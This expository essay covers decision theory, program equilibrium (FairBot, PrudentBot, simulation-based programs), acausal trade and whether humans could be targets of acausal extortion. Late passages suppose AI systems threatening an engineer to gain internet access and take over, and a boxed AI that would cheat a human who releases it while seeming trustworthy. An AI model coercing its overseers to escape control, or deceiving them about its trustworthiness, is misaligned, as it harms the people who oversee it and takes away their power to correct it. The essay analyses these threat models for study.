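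| What the player knew | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|
| **The opponent had defected** | 3% |
| **The opponent had cooperated** | 16% |
| **Nothing about the opponent's choice** | 37% |

The figures imply that in at least 18% of cases, a student cooperated without knowing the opponent's choice but would have defected after learning it, whichever choice it was. A causal decision theorist who cares only about her own payoff would defect in all three versions. An evidential decision theorist might well follow the students' pattern, because her choice stops being evidence about the opponent's once she knows what the opponent chose.

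Shafir and Tversky called the behavior quasi-magical thinking. They suggested that people act as if their choice could influence the other player's, without really believing that it can. Alternatively, students who didn't know the opponent's choice may not have worked out what they would do in each case, or they may have felt a duty to cooperate that weakened once they knew they could win.

The percentages describe how individuals respond to information. They don't show whether a student who cooperated was more likely to have an opponent who also cooperated, which is what *p* and *q* measure. A high rate of matching choices wouldn't show this either. If 90% of people cooperate for their own independent reasons, 82% of pairs will make the same choice, but a player who defects will still have a 90% chance of facing an opponent who cooperates.

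A better experiment would compare pairs of similar people, such as identical twins, with random pairs, and check whether one person's choice helps predict the other's. The results would give an agent who follows evidential decision theory some of the correlations she needs. They would not show an agent who follows timeless decision theory whether the twins share a computation or only a temperament. Forcing one twin to defect wouldn't settle this either, because the other twin would choose as before in either case.

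## What must two agents know about each other to trade?

Two agents can make little use of a link between their decisions unless they have reason to believe it exists. In the story of the two fields, the stargazer knows that the gardener's decision depends on the same reasoning as hers only because that is a premise of the story. In a real case, she would need evidence about how he decides. She could get it by simulating him, but his decision depends on what he expects from her, so he would have to simulate her as well.

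### Why mutual simulation never ends

Suppose the stargazer's rule is to simulate the gardener, give up her field if the simulated gardener gives up his, and keep it otherwise. If he decides without thinking about her, the simulation ends and she can decide. But if he follows the same rule, the simulated gardener must simulate her before he can decide, and the stargazer in that simulation must simulate him. Each simulation depends on another inside it, without end, so neither of them ever decides.

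She could instead look for an outcome that fits both rules, but two outcomes do, one where both give and one where both keep. If the gardener's rule were to do the opposite of what she does, no outcome would fit. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that such a search often finds several consistent outcomes or none, so it is not a usable procedure.

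One-way simulation avoids this problem. Newcomb's predictor can simulate the player because the player does not simulate the predictor. The stargazer's rule would also work if she published it before the gardener chose, since he would see that she was going to copy his choice.

### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have found several ways to avoid the regress when players can inspect each other's reasoning. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), the players of a game submit computer programs that choose for them, and each program receives the other's code as input. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

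Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always finish. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allowed any program but made payoffs shrink the longer the programs ran.

The simplest cooperative program gives if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise keeps. If the stargazer and the gardener both submit it, both give and each gets 2. If he submits anything else, her program keeps, and he can get at most 0. Economists described this program in the 1980s, and Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

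CliqueBot avoids the regress by comparing texts instead of predicting behavior, which makes it fragile. If one copy has an extra space, both programs keep their fields. Looser comparisons are easy to exploit. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained certain words. As he remembers it, the winner contained the words and defected anyway.

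Readable code also leaves the terms of a trade open. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. For example, the stargazer could submit a program that gives 60% of the time if the gardener submits a particular program that always gives, and that always keeps otherwise. She would average 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, and he would average 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8. He would accept, because he would get nothing if he submitted any other program. He would prefer such a deal to none as long as her program gave more than a third of the time.

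Game theorists often welcome such a result because it makes cooperation possible. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about it because it also makes many bad outcomes stable.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could recognise a willing partner whose code was written differently from its own. Their program, FairBot, searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot does not need to run its opponent, because a proof can establish what a program will output. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

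FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, so if its axioms prove only truths, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate first, which suggests that both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none answered correctly at first.

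If the stargazer and the gardener each submit a FairBot, the two programs cooperate. Let A be the sentence "her program gives to his", and B the sentence "his program gives to hers".

1. Her code implies that if B is provable, then A is true, because her program gives once it finds a proof of B.
2. His code implies that if A is provable, then B is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
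4. The first three steps use only the two programs' code and elementary logic, so the axioms prove the conclusion of step 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, which also lay behind the spurious proof about the $5 note, the axioms therefore prove "A and B" itself.
6. Each program finds the proof it was looking for, and both give.

Löb's theorem, used in step 5, is surprising, but its proof is short. Let S be the sentence "A and B". Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L were provable. The axioms could then also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is routine arithmetic. Combined with L, that fact would let them prove S, and by step 3, S would be true. So if L is provable, S is true. This conclusion is equivalent to L, so the argument proves L. Since L is provable, S is true.

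*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a shorter version for a FairBot facing its own copy. The version with two separate programs matters more for trade because it doesn't require the programs to be alike. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots can cooperate when written in different programming languages, and even when they use somewhat different axioms.

They still need to be looking for the same thing. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. If two programs each defected on finding a proof that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, both would defect by the same argument. Löb's theorem can make bad outcomes self-fulfilling as well as good ones, so the players have to choose programs that look for a proof of the good outcome.

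FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would gain more by defecting. Under timeless decision theory, the stargazer should keep her field if the gardener builds telescopes out of habit, and Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to behave similarly. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators.

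The further proof needs slightly stronger axioms. To prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must prove that no proof of the defector's cooperation exists. This requires assuming that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, which those axioms cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore adds their consistency as an extra axiom for this one check.

### Proofs of limited length

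A program that searches through all possible proofs may never stop, so no physical computer could run FairBot as described. Critch showed that cooperation survives when each program examines only proofs up to a certain number of characters. His theorem covers any two agents that meet three conditions:

- **Fairness.** Each agent cooperates if there is a proof, of at most *k* + *G*(*ℓ*) characters, that the other will cooperate with it. This fact about the agent must itself be provable. Here *k* is the agent's basic search allowance, *ℓ* is the length of its opponent's code, and *G* is an increasing function that allows longer searches against longer programs.
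- **Compact encoding.** To reason about its own proofs, a formal system has to encode them, which can make them longer. If *E*(*n*) is an upper limit on the encoded length of a proof of *n* characters, then *E*(*c* log *k*) must grow more slowly than *k* for any constant *c*.
- **Enough extra searching.** There must be a function *f* that grows more slowly than *k* but faster than *E*(*c* log *k*), with *G*(*ℓ*) greater than 6*f*(2^*ℓ*).

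The two agents then cooperate whenever both their allowances exceed a certain threshold. The allowances do not have to be equal, so an agent with modest computing power can cooperate with a much stronger one.

Critch expects the encoded length to be roughly proportional to the original length in a well-designed system, which makes the second condition easy to meet. In that case *f* could be the square of log₂ *k*, and *G*(*ℓ*) would have to exceed 6*ℓ*². Against a program of 1,000 characters, the agent would extend its search by a little over six million characters. The number of possible proofs multiplies with each added character, so trying them all would be infeasible, and a real agent would need a much more efficient way to find the right one. The theorem also gives no value for the threshold.

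A simpler relative of FairBot doesn't need Löb's theorem. It searches for a proof of "if this program cooperates, its opponent cooperates" and cooperates if it finds one. When the opponent is an exact copy, both halves of that sentence are the same statement, so the proof is trivial. If the copies differ only in spacing, the proof is slightly harder.

### A program that sometimes cooperates without looking

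Proofs are hard to find when the opponent is a large neural network that nobody understands. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to simulation and stopped the regress by having his program cooperate with a small probability ε without running a simulation. Otherwise, the program simulates its opponent playing against it and copies what the simulated opponent does.

When two of these programs meet, the first probably simulates the second, which probably simulates the first, and so on. But each program has a chance ε of cooperating without running another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies the one it simulated, up to the two real players. Both players therefore always cooperate, however small ε is.

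Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. His program goes through a similar sequence in simulation before making its one real move.

The choice of ε involves a compromise. A small ε makes for long chains of simulations, while a large one gives more away to opponents that never cooperate. With the stargazer's payoffs, the figures are:

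| Chance of giving outright (ε) | Average number of nested simulations | Average loss to an opponent that always keeps | Average gain for that opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **10%** | 9 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **50%** | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

An opponent who gives gets 2, so keeping doesn't pay in any of these cases. It would pay only if ε were above two-thirds.

Filan objected that running through the same exchange dozens of times seems wasteful. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a program could analyse its opponent first, recognise the pattern and work out the result without running every level.

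The stargazer and the gardener don't have to use the same method. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) concerns programs that search for proofs and programs that simulate. Suppose she looks for a proof that he will give if she does, and he uses the simulating program. His program either gives outright or copies hers, so if hers gives, his does too. She can easily prove this, so she gives, and he does too. This is encouraging for strangers, who can't agree on a method beforehand.

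Oesterheld's program cooperates with opponents that would have cooperated anyway. He told Filan that this may not always be a mistake, because a clever opponent might pick at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that treat unconditional cooperators well. But the argument depends on someone having chosen the opponent's program strategically, and nobody gains by cooperating with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it.

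### Three players and shared randomness

Simulation becomes harder with a third player. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 10%, the average is 1.8, so the simulations multiply faster than they end.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every player in the earlier rounds by deleting numbers from the start of the sequence. The count shrinks at each level of simulation, so the process must end. Cooper and colleagues proved that these programs, without comparing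 texts, can sustain nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's could.

They also proved that programs relying on simulation cannot achieve all of Tennenholtz's outcomes without shared randomness. Oesterheld described the difficulty to Filan in the February 2026 interview. Suppose that two players can deter a third, Alice, only by punishing her together, and that she cheats rarely, using private random numbers to decide when. The other two simulate her with different random numbers, so one may see her cheat while the other sees her behave. They then fail to act together, and neither simulation shows what she will actually do. Agents in separate regions of the universe have no shared source of randomness, so a simulated deal among many of them would face this problem. The stargazer's trade avoids it because it has only two parties.

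### Language models that play with visible code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models understand and write programs of this kind. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, getting 88% right when the strategies had uninformative names and still 84% after the researchers replaced nearly every meaningful word in the code with a random string. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

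This task is easier than FairBot's, because the imagined opponent never reacts. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Over ten stages, each copy could see its opponent's previous program and revise its own. Some copies had instructions to maximise their score, others to do so without exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it was advantageous.

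The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models instead studied what their opponents had done and rewrote their own programs in response. In a simulated evolutionary contest based on the average scores, a population of cooperative agents was stable in the prisoner's dilemma, and so was a population of deceptive agents. In a more complex coin-collecting game, plain score-maximisers took over the population.

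These results suggest that language models of 2025 could already make some use of visible code, although they did not cooperate reliably. The results are weaker evidence for trade between strangers, because the models learned largely from earlier stages, while the stargazer and the gardener each make only one decision and have no history. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that they assumed perfect transparency, which real agents may not have.

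### What changes when nobody can read the code

All these programs receive their opponent's code as input. The players know who the opponent is and that the code they receive is the code that will run. This makes the setting less acausal than it looks. If the stargazer submits FairBot, her submission causes the gardener's program to read it and respond. She could choose FairBot even if she were a causal decision theorist, since a program equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium in the choice of programs.

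Critch sees a challenge to causal decision theory once the programs are running. If two FairBots on separate computers print their answers at the same moment, neither answer can affect the other, so by causal standards each program would do better to print "defect". Critch replies that nobody can defect against FairBot and still have it cooperate, so it makes no sense to count that outcome as an option. This resembles the timeless view of a game between copies. But each program still benefits through an earlier causal route, because its opponent reads its code before answering.

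The stargazer has no such route to a gardener whose region has never had contact with hers. The post *Acausal Trade* reserves "fully" acausal for agents who will never interact, even after deciding, which excludes copies in adjacent rooms who will meet later. In a fully acausal trade, the stargazer would have to infer the gardener's code from a theory of how minds arise. She would end up with a range of possible gardeners, and a proof about one might not apply to the others.

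Agents can also have partial knowledge of each other. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that the constitutions and laws of human institutions are something like partly readable code. An AI developer might reveal a language model's prompt but not the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to it. Oesterheld thinks that players will usually see only part of each other's code, and that this may help, because less information can leave fewer bad equilibria. In one setting that he and others have studied, each player learns only how similar the other is to itself, though something must still have observed both players to measure the similarity.

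### A short argument in place of a whole mind

Someone who hopes for distant trade can reply that the stargazer doesn't need to know most of the gardener's code. The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses only one fact about each, that it will cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will. The rest of each program could be anything that doesn't interfere. Critch drew on this idea to suggest that distant agents could reason about each other through self-validating arguments instead of simulations. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, has similarly argued that a short shared "contract" is enough.

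For example, the contract might be one sentence: "Give up something worth 1 to you if doing so provides 3 to an agent in the mirror-image position who follows this sentence." The stargazer and the gardener could each understand this completely without understanding each other. Each would work out what follows from it, and they would reach the same answer for the same reason two calculators do. A short argument also has fewer steps at which they could reason differently.

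The contract only reduces the problem, because the stargazer still has to know that the gardener will think of this sentence and let it determine what he does. The gardener might understand and admire the argument but still keep his field. The fairness condition in Critch's theorem rules this out, because the agents can prove that a suitable proof will lead to cooperation. One can establish that by reading a program, which the stargazer doesn't have.

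She might accept a greater than one-in-three chance that he follows the contract, which is enough for this trade if he otherwise decides independently of her. But nobody has shown that the self-supporting part of the argument works as well with probabilities. Filan regards the proofs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other. He hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, but said he did not know whether it does.

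The agents also have to choose the same contract. Another contract might require two fields in return for one, and if each agent followed a different contract, both would have reasoned correctly and still failed to trade. They may both choose the simplest contract, particularly when their positions are as symmetrical as those of the stargazer and the gardener. Simplicity is less helpful when there are several natural ways to divide things fairly.

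### Heinen's dilemma

*Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen, 2022) argues that acausal trade between universes is impossible, whether or not the traders simulate each other perfectly. The paper responds to a speculative essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which superintelligent AI systems in separate universes simulate one another, negotiate with the simulations, and rewrite themselves to pursue a compromise among all their values.

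Heinen argues that a perfect simulation is qualitatively identical to a real universe and therefore is one. A trader has to observe its simulation to learn from it, but that observation would be communication between real universes, which Alexander assumes is impossible. On this view, a perfect simulation is useless to the trader who runs it.

Two universes can be identical in quality without being equally cut off from a trader, so the argument's inference from one to the other is too quick. If one of the universes is running on the trader's computer, the trader can inspect the computer's memory. Because the two universes match, the trader also learns about the distant one, even though nothing travels between them. In the same way, an engineer can learn what a calculator on Venus displays by looking at one on Mars that is running the same calculation.

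Heinen's stronger objection is that observing the simulation would change the trader. The partner's simulation would have to include that change, and the trader's simulation would have to include the partner's response to it. This is the regress of mutual simulation again. It defeats traders who insist on simulating each other completely, but not FairBot, which runs no simulation, or Oesterheld's program, which sometimes stops without simulating its partner.

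Heinen argues that if the simulations are imperfect, small errors will grow until each simulation no longer matches the universe it simulates, and the traders will have no way to detect this. A simpler mind would also fall behind when it tried to simulate a more complex one. The traders would need to agree on a limit to their complexity, but they could reach that agreement only by trading, which already requires the limit.

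This is a serious difficulty for Alexander's traders, who are supposed to track whole universes in real time. But the stargazer only wants to know whether the gardener gives up one field. She might correctly predict his answer to a simple question even though her forecast of the weather in his desert would soon go wrong, just as two people with very different lives will agree on 507 divided by 13. A moderate link between their decisions is enough, so she doesn't need to be certain. Critch's theorem allows the agents to have different amounts of computing power, so they don't always need to agree on a limit on complexity either.

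Heinen's objection is stronger if the gardener's decision depends on the details of his life. An error in simulating his childhood could then produce a man who answers differently, and the stargazer could not detect it. Simulation can therefore support a distant trade only where the decision does not depend on such details, and in those cases a short argument might work as well as a simulation.

### Partners who may not exist

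FairBot knows it has an opponent, but the stargazer may not know whether there is a gardener. Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade*, the introduction to a series of posts, offers a model of this situation. The model has a number of rooms, each with some probability of containing an agent. Every agent has its own utility function and can act only in its own room, where it may sacrifice some of its utility to benefit others. The agents never meet, and they may be unsure who exists and what the others want. To keep the model simple, Armstrong leaves out infinite universes and bargaining, and treats a deal as fair if both sides benefit equally.

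The stargazer's trade fits this model with two rooms. She knows that she exists, so planting trees costs her 1 for certain. If the gardener exists with probability *e*, and his decision would then depend fully on hers, she expects to gain 3*e*. She should give only if *e* is above a third. If there is also a chance *c* that he follows the same contract, she should give only if

*e* × *c* > 1/3

A 60% chance that he exists and a 50% chance that he would follow the contract would each be high enough alone, but the chance of both is 30%, which is too low, so she keeps her field.

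He makes the same calculation about her. If he thinks there is only a 20% chance that a stargazer exists, he will keep his field. If she can foresee this, she will keep hers, even if she is certain that he exists. The trade therefore depends on whichever of them is more doubtful that the other exists. An agent with very unusual values is at a disadvantage, because few others will think its existence likely enough to justify helping it.

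When agents can choose how much to give, doubt about each other's existence reduces the expected gain from trade in two ways. Each agent is less likely to receive anything, and each gives less. Suppose giving an amount *x* lowers the giver's utility by *x*²/2 and raises the receiver's by *x*, so each additional unit is a greater loss to the giver than the last. Both agents think the other exists with probability *e*, and they choose the same amount. Each expects to gain *ex* − *x*²/2, which is greatest when *x* equals *e*.

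| Chance that the other exists | Amount each gives | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **50%** | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| **10%** | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Halving the probability halves both the chance of a return and its size, so the expected gain falls to a quarter, much as in Treutlein's model of rare partners. Any effort that doesn't shrink with the size of the trade, such as working out what a possible partner wants, would make the smallest trades not worth making.

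In a very large universe, the stargazer can be nearly certain that gardeners exist somewhere. But agents who want many other things will exist too, and she has only one field to offer them. She is then unsure which partners to serve, rather than whether she has any.

Armstrong also excludes trade before existence. In his model, a stargazer owes nothing to gardeners just because she might have been one, and she has no reason to help agents unless others give her something in return. An updateless stargazer might reject this restriction for the same reason that she gives up a field she won on a coin toss. If she and the gardener each have probability *e* of existing, the policy "give if you exist" is worth 3*e* − *e* = 2*e* by her standards, which is positive for any *e* above zero. This counts telescopes that the gardener builds even if the stargazer never exists.

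From that standpoint, doubt about whether a partner exists no longer rules out the trade. But the same reasoning applies to every agent that could have existed, including those who would have wanted fewer telescopes. Armstrong warns that dropping the restriction could change acausal trade radically, perhaps leading everyone to maximise a single utility function that combines the wishes of all possible agents.

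## Could a human model a threatener well enough to be threatened?

Alice pays Bob because she has read his code and knows that he will punish a refusal. No human has read the code of a future superintelligence, or of an alien in another part of the universe. Yudkowsky thinks this ignorance protects people, because a threatener gains nothing by punishing someone who could not tell whether it would carry out the threat.

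### Why a threatener would rather bluff

Yudkowsky made this objection in a 2014 statement that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes. A threatener wants its target to comply, but punishing her would use up resources. So it does best if she believes the threat and it never carries it out, whatever she does. He compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player would most like to defect while the other player cooperates because he believes she will cooperate only if he does. The other player needs to know a great deal about her to rule this out.

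A householder who wants to keep burglars away has a similar choice. She can put up a sign warning of a fierce dog, or put up the sign and also buy the dog. If burglars read the sign from the road and never come close enough to hear barking, the dog costs her money and deters no more burglars than the sign alone would.

Yudkowsky wrote that two AI systems might solve this problem if they knew each other very well and both badly wanted to cooperate, but that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target of such blackmail even by trying. A potential target also has no reason to try, because learning to recognise real threats only gives threateners a reason to make them. A trader, by contrast, benefits from being able to check that her partner will keep his side of the deal.

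He added that there were further obstacles but would not describe them, in case somebody found a way around them. Others can therefore judge his objection only by the arguments he published.

He gives no formula, but the condition under which Bob's threat is worth making can illustrate the point, with a bluffer in place of a Bob who spares Alice. Let *a* be the chance that the target complies with a real threatener, and *b* the chance that she complies with a bluffer. If her compliance is worth *V* and punishing her costs *c*, follow-through pays only if

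(*a* − *b*) · *V* > (1 − *a*) · *c*

If the target can't tell a real threatener from a bluffer, *a* equals *b* and punishing her only leaves the threatener worse off. This holds however frightened she is. If she is 90% likely to comply with either, a bluffer gets most of what a threatener could hope for without having to punish her.

### Cheap punishment

Critics of the objection point out that the required difference can be very small. Suppose that *V* is 1,000, *c* is 1 and only 1% of targets comply with a real threatener. Out of 100,000 targets, 1,000 comply and 99,000 refuse. Punishing everyone who refuses costs 99,000, which is what 99 compliant targets are worth. So punishing pays if more than 99 of the 1,000 would have ignored a bluffer, a difference between *a* and *b* of about 0.001. Other costs give these results:

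| Cost of each punishment | How many of the 1,000 must be people who would have ignored a bluffer |
|---|---|
| **0.01** | at least 1 |
| **1** | more than 99 |
| **10** | more than 990 |
| **20** | more than 1,980, so punishing never pays |

A superintelligence with the resources of a galaxy might need almost none of them to punish a simulated person. In that case, the objection holds only if *a* and *b* are almost exactly equal, which is a strong claim to make about billions of people.

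Defenders answer that a superintelligence could become extremely sure that a particular person's choice did not depend on its own. It could study what she had read and written, or scan her brain, and see that she never examined anything that would have distinguished a real threatener from a bluffer. Some defenders would put the chance that her choice did depend on the superintelligence's below 10⁻²⁴, roughly the chance of correctly predicting 80 coin tosses in a row, though this number is a guess. But the threatener does seem likely to know much more about *a* and *b* than the target does, and if the target had no relevant information, the threatener would find that out.

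We also can't infer that *a* is larger than *b* from the fact that following through would take few resources. The few people who could recognise a real threatener would have thought hard about threats, and many of them might have concluded that they should refuse. In that case a real threatener would get less compliance than a bluffer, and following through would be a mistake even if it took no resources.

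Two essays on ordinary extortion help to show what a low cost can and can't do. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* imagines someone with a button that destroys another person's $10,000 and costs her $500 to press. She demands $1,000. The essay compares three pairs of amounts:

- She stands to gain $1,000 and to lose $500, a ratio of 2.
- The victim loses $1,000 by paying and a further $9,000 by refusing, a ratio of about 0.11.
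- The button does 20 times as much damage to the victim as to her.

The essay suggests that extortion works well only if the first and third ratios are above 1 and the second is below 1. A superintelligence would easily meet all three conditions if it demanded modest effort and threatened a terrible punishment that took few resources to carry out. But the ratios describe the stakes, and the essay leaves open how to account for credibility. If *a* equals *b*, no ratio of *V* to *c* is large enough for the threat to work.

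The essay also observes that larger threats usually take more resources to carry out, which gives a threatener some reason to keep its threats moderate. A bluffer has no such reason, because a larger imaginary punishment takes no more resources than a smaller one. A threatener therefore saves more resources by bluffing when the punishment people imagine is worse.

Reputation can also change how much a threatener loses by following through. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, following through may make others fear the threatener and believe its later threats, or it may make them unwilling to deal with it. The essay suggests, with little confidence, that the effect would be bad for the threatener in most cases. If an AI gained more in reputation than it lost by punishing people, it would have a reason to punish them regardless of what they knew about it.

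### Predicting an agent, knowing how it decides and verifying that it would follow through

People who disagree about whether a human could "model" a superintelligence often have different kinds of knowledge in mind. The least demanding kind is being able to predict some of what an agent would do. A moderately skilled chess player can predict that Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen, even though she can't predict its next move. Some people who fear acausal threats use this comparison to argue that they can predict a superintelligence would want to exist.

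It is harder to know an agent's decision procedure, meaning what its choices depend on and how. Alice must know this to work out that Bob would punish her *because* the punishment influences her, and that he would stop if it didn't.

Verifying follow-through is harder still, because the target has to distinguish an agent that would punish her from one that wouldn't but looks the same in every respect she can examine. Understanding most of a mind may not be enough. In an example from debates about bargaining with AI systems, a superintelligent AI contains a few extra parts that humans don't understand, including an arbitrary password. The AI keeps its agreements only with agents that understand it well enough to read the password, such as another superintelligence. A human who examines the rest of its code would think the AI trustworthy and be cheated.

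| Could a human do this for... | another human? | a short program? | a superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predict what it would do** | Often, if she knows the person | Yes | Only in broad outline |
| **Know how it decides** | Roughly | Yes, by reading the code | No, though she can guess at the kind of theory it uses |
| **Verify that it would follow through** | Sometimes, from a long record | Yes, if she knows that this code will run and that nobody can stop it | No |

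Humans who make threats can give their targets evidence of intentions the targets can't see. Kidnappers who have killed earlier hostages have a record, and a threatener can carry out part of a threat to show that the rest is serious. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that these methods fail if the threatener can act only in the distant future, after the conflict is over. An acausal threatener has the same problem, since nothing it does can reach the target before she decides.

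Even an AI that can talk to its target may find it hard to convince him that its threat is real. In one of the essay's scenarios, an AI that could take over the world if it had internet access tells an engineer to connect it, and threatens to find another way out and kill him if he refuses. According to the essay, it is unclear whether the AI could make this threat credible, since it would no longer need the threat after taking over, but an unprepared engineer would probably still give in.

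Lack of verification also undermines trades between humans and powerful AI systems. Suppose a woman controls whether an AI leaves a sealed computer, and offers to release it in return for half of the reachable universe. She studies its code, thinks there is a 50% chance that it will keep the bargain, and releases it because a quarter of the universe in expectation is better than her alternatives. An AI that intended to cheat would have looked the same to her, so she would have released it too, and it would have ended up with everything instead of half. The AI therefore gains nothing by keeping the bargain, and would have a reason to keep it only if her decision to release the AI depended on whether it was honest.

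The AI in this story has a reason to make its mind easy to read, but it has a stronger reason to *seem* easy to read, so questioning it might not help her. A threatener in the far future or in another region can't try to persuade its target this way, so it has a harder time deceiving her but also can't show her that it is sincere.

The objection depends on human ignorance, so it may not apply to minds that know more. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that such threats probably don't work between humans and AI systems, but was quite worried about what advanced AI systems might do to each other, because they might know enough to make the threats work. The commenter wanted future AI systems to be good at philosophy as well as well-intentioned, so that they could correct their users' mistakes about such questions instead of deferring to them.

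### Whether a rough model is enough

People who think humans are vulnerable often answer that the target doesn't need a detailed model. Some cite Yudkowsky's view that it could be rational to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with an AI from another universe that cares only about making paperclips. They argue that if a human can deal with so alien a mind, she shouldn't need to know more about a threatener. But in that puzzle, the players' knowledge of each other is normally assumed. In 2014 Yudkowsky held that without such knowledge even mutually beneficial cooperation would fail.

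A rough model of the threatener can certainly make the target comply, but it is less clear that it makes her compliance depend on what the threatener really does. Suppose that half of all possible superintelligences reason in the timeless way, and that 60% of these would punish people who refuse, compared with 10% of the rest. Suppose also that the target can tell which kind will exist and complies only if it is the timeless kind. She then complies with about 86% of the systems that would punish her and 31% of those that would not, so following through on the threat appears to gain the threatener much more compliance.

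Being willing to punish the human doesn't make her more likely to comply with any one of these systems. A system that uses timeless decision theory gets her compliance whether or not it would punish her, because she responds only to the kind of reasoning it uses. Her choice and the system's are correlated because that kind of reasoning influences both. A superintelligence that knows its own design can take this into account, just as a person who has noticed her craving for gum learns nothing more about her genes from chewing it.

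A rough model would be enough if it captured the step in the threatener's reasoning that determines whether the threatener carries out the threat. The short arguments that Critch proposes in *Acausal normalcy* might capture that step for threats as well as for trades. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a target's conclusion about punishment follows the threatener's real decision, and that her conclusion is otherwise independent of it. If she complies whenever she expects punishment, *a* exceeds *b* by 0.001, which is just enough with a value of 1,000 and a cost of 1.

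This reply would restore the link, and nobody can prove that the chance is zero. But the target has to be right about more than the argument. The AI in the password example might follow every step she does and still act differently because of something she never saw. Understanding an argument about what timeless agents do also doesn't make her a timeless agent, so she may work out what the threatener would do and then act for reasons unrelated to her conclusion.

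The householder's dog suggests a subtler reply. Burglars take signs seriously only because enough houses with signs have dogs. If every householder bluffed, burglars would eventually ignore the signs. A householder who saw herself as deciding for everyone who reasons as she does might therefore buy a dog. Future AI systems might likewise see that if they all bluffed, people would have no reason to fear any of them.

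Burglars can learn from being bitten that guard dogs are a real threat, but people living now will never hear about punishments that future systems inflict on simulations. Their beliefs about those systems, individually or as a group, therefore rest on argument. The systems have a reason to keep the threat real only if people would otherwise realise it was empty, which would require people to already be able to distinguish a world of real threateners from a world of bluffers.

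### A less intelligent threatener

Even an alien of human intelligence that commands a superintelligence might be hard to model well enough to tell whether its threat is real. A person can easily imagine the alien thinking, "I will have her tortured unless she does what I want", but a bluffing alien could think the same thing and then decide that the torture isn't worth the trouble. The alien's thoughts would also depend on what it saw when it watched her, so a detailed model of the alien would have to include its model of her.

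An alien could be about as intelligent as a human and still think in unfamiliar ways. People vary widely in how vindictive they are and how much they care about keeping their word, and we know nothing about how aliens vary in these traits. A person who imagines how an alien would think is likely to imagine someone much like herself.

A less intelligent threatener does restore the link when the target knows that particular threatener well. The woman who resolved to smash a headstone has a cousin who grew up with her and may remember which of her childhood threats she carried out. Suppose the cousin would weed the grave with 60% probability if the woman really meant it, and 40% if she didn't. A policy of following through would then benefit her on average as long as smashing the headstone harmed her less than half as much as the weeding benefited her. The cousin's knowledge comes from living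 with her for years, and no human has that kind of experience with an alien in another region.

A short program would be easier to model than either. But someone has to choose to run it, and to leave it running when it punishes a target who has refused, so the target would have to model that person too.

### A threatener that does all the modelling

Contrary to another reply, the target's limited intelligence matters even if a superintelligence can simulate her perfectly. The superintelligence would know whether she had imagined it, what she expected it to do and whether she would comply, which makes its behavior depend on her choice. But following through benefits the threatener only if her choice also depends on what it does, and being simulated gives her no information about that. The threatener would learn *a* and *b* from a perfect simulation, including whether they are equal.

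Better prediction could make punishment rarer. *Research priorities for preventing threats* points out that a threatener that predicts perfectly threatens only targets who will give in, so it never has to follow through. It could instead commit to threatening everyone, but that works only on a target who knows about the commitment, so the problem of verification returns.

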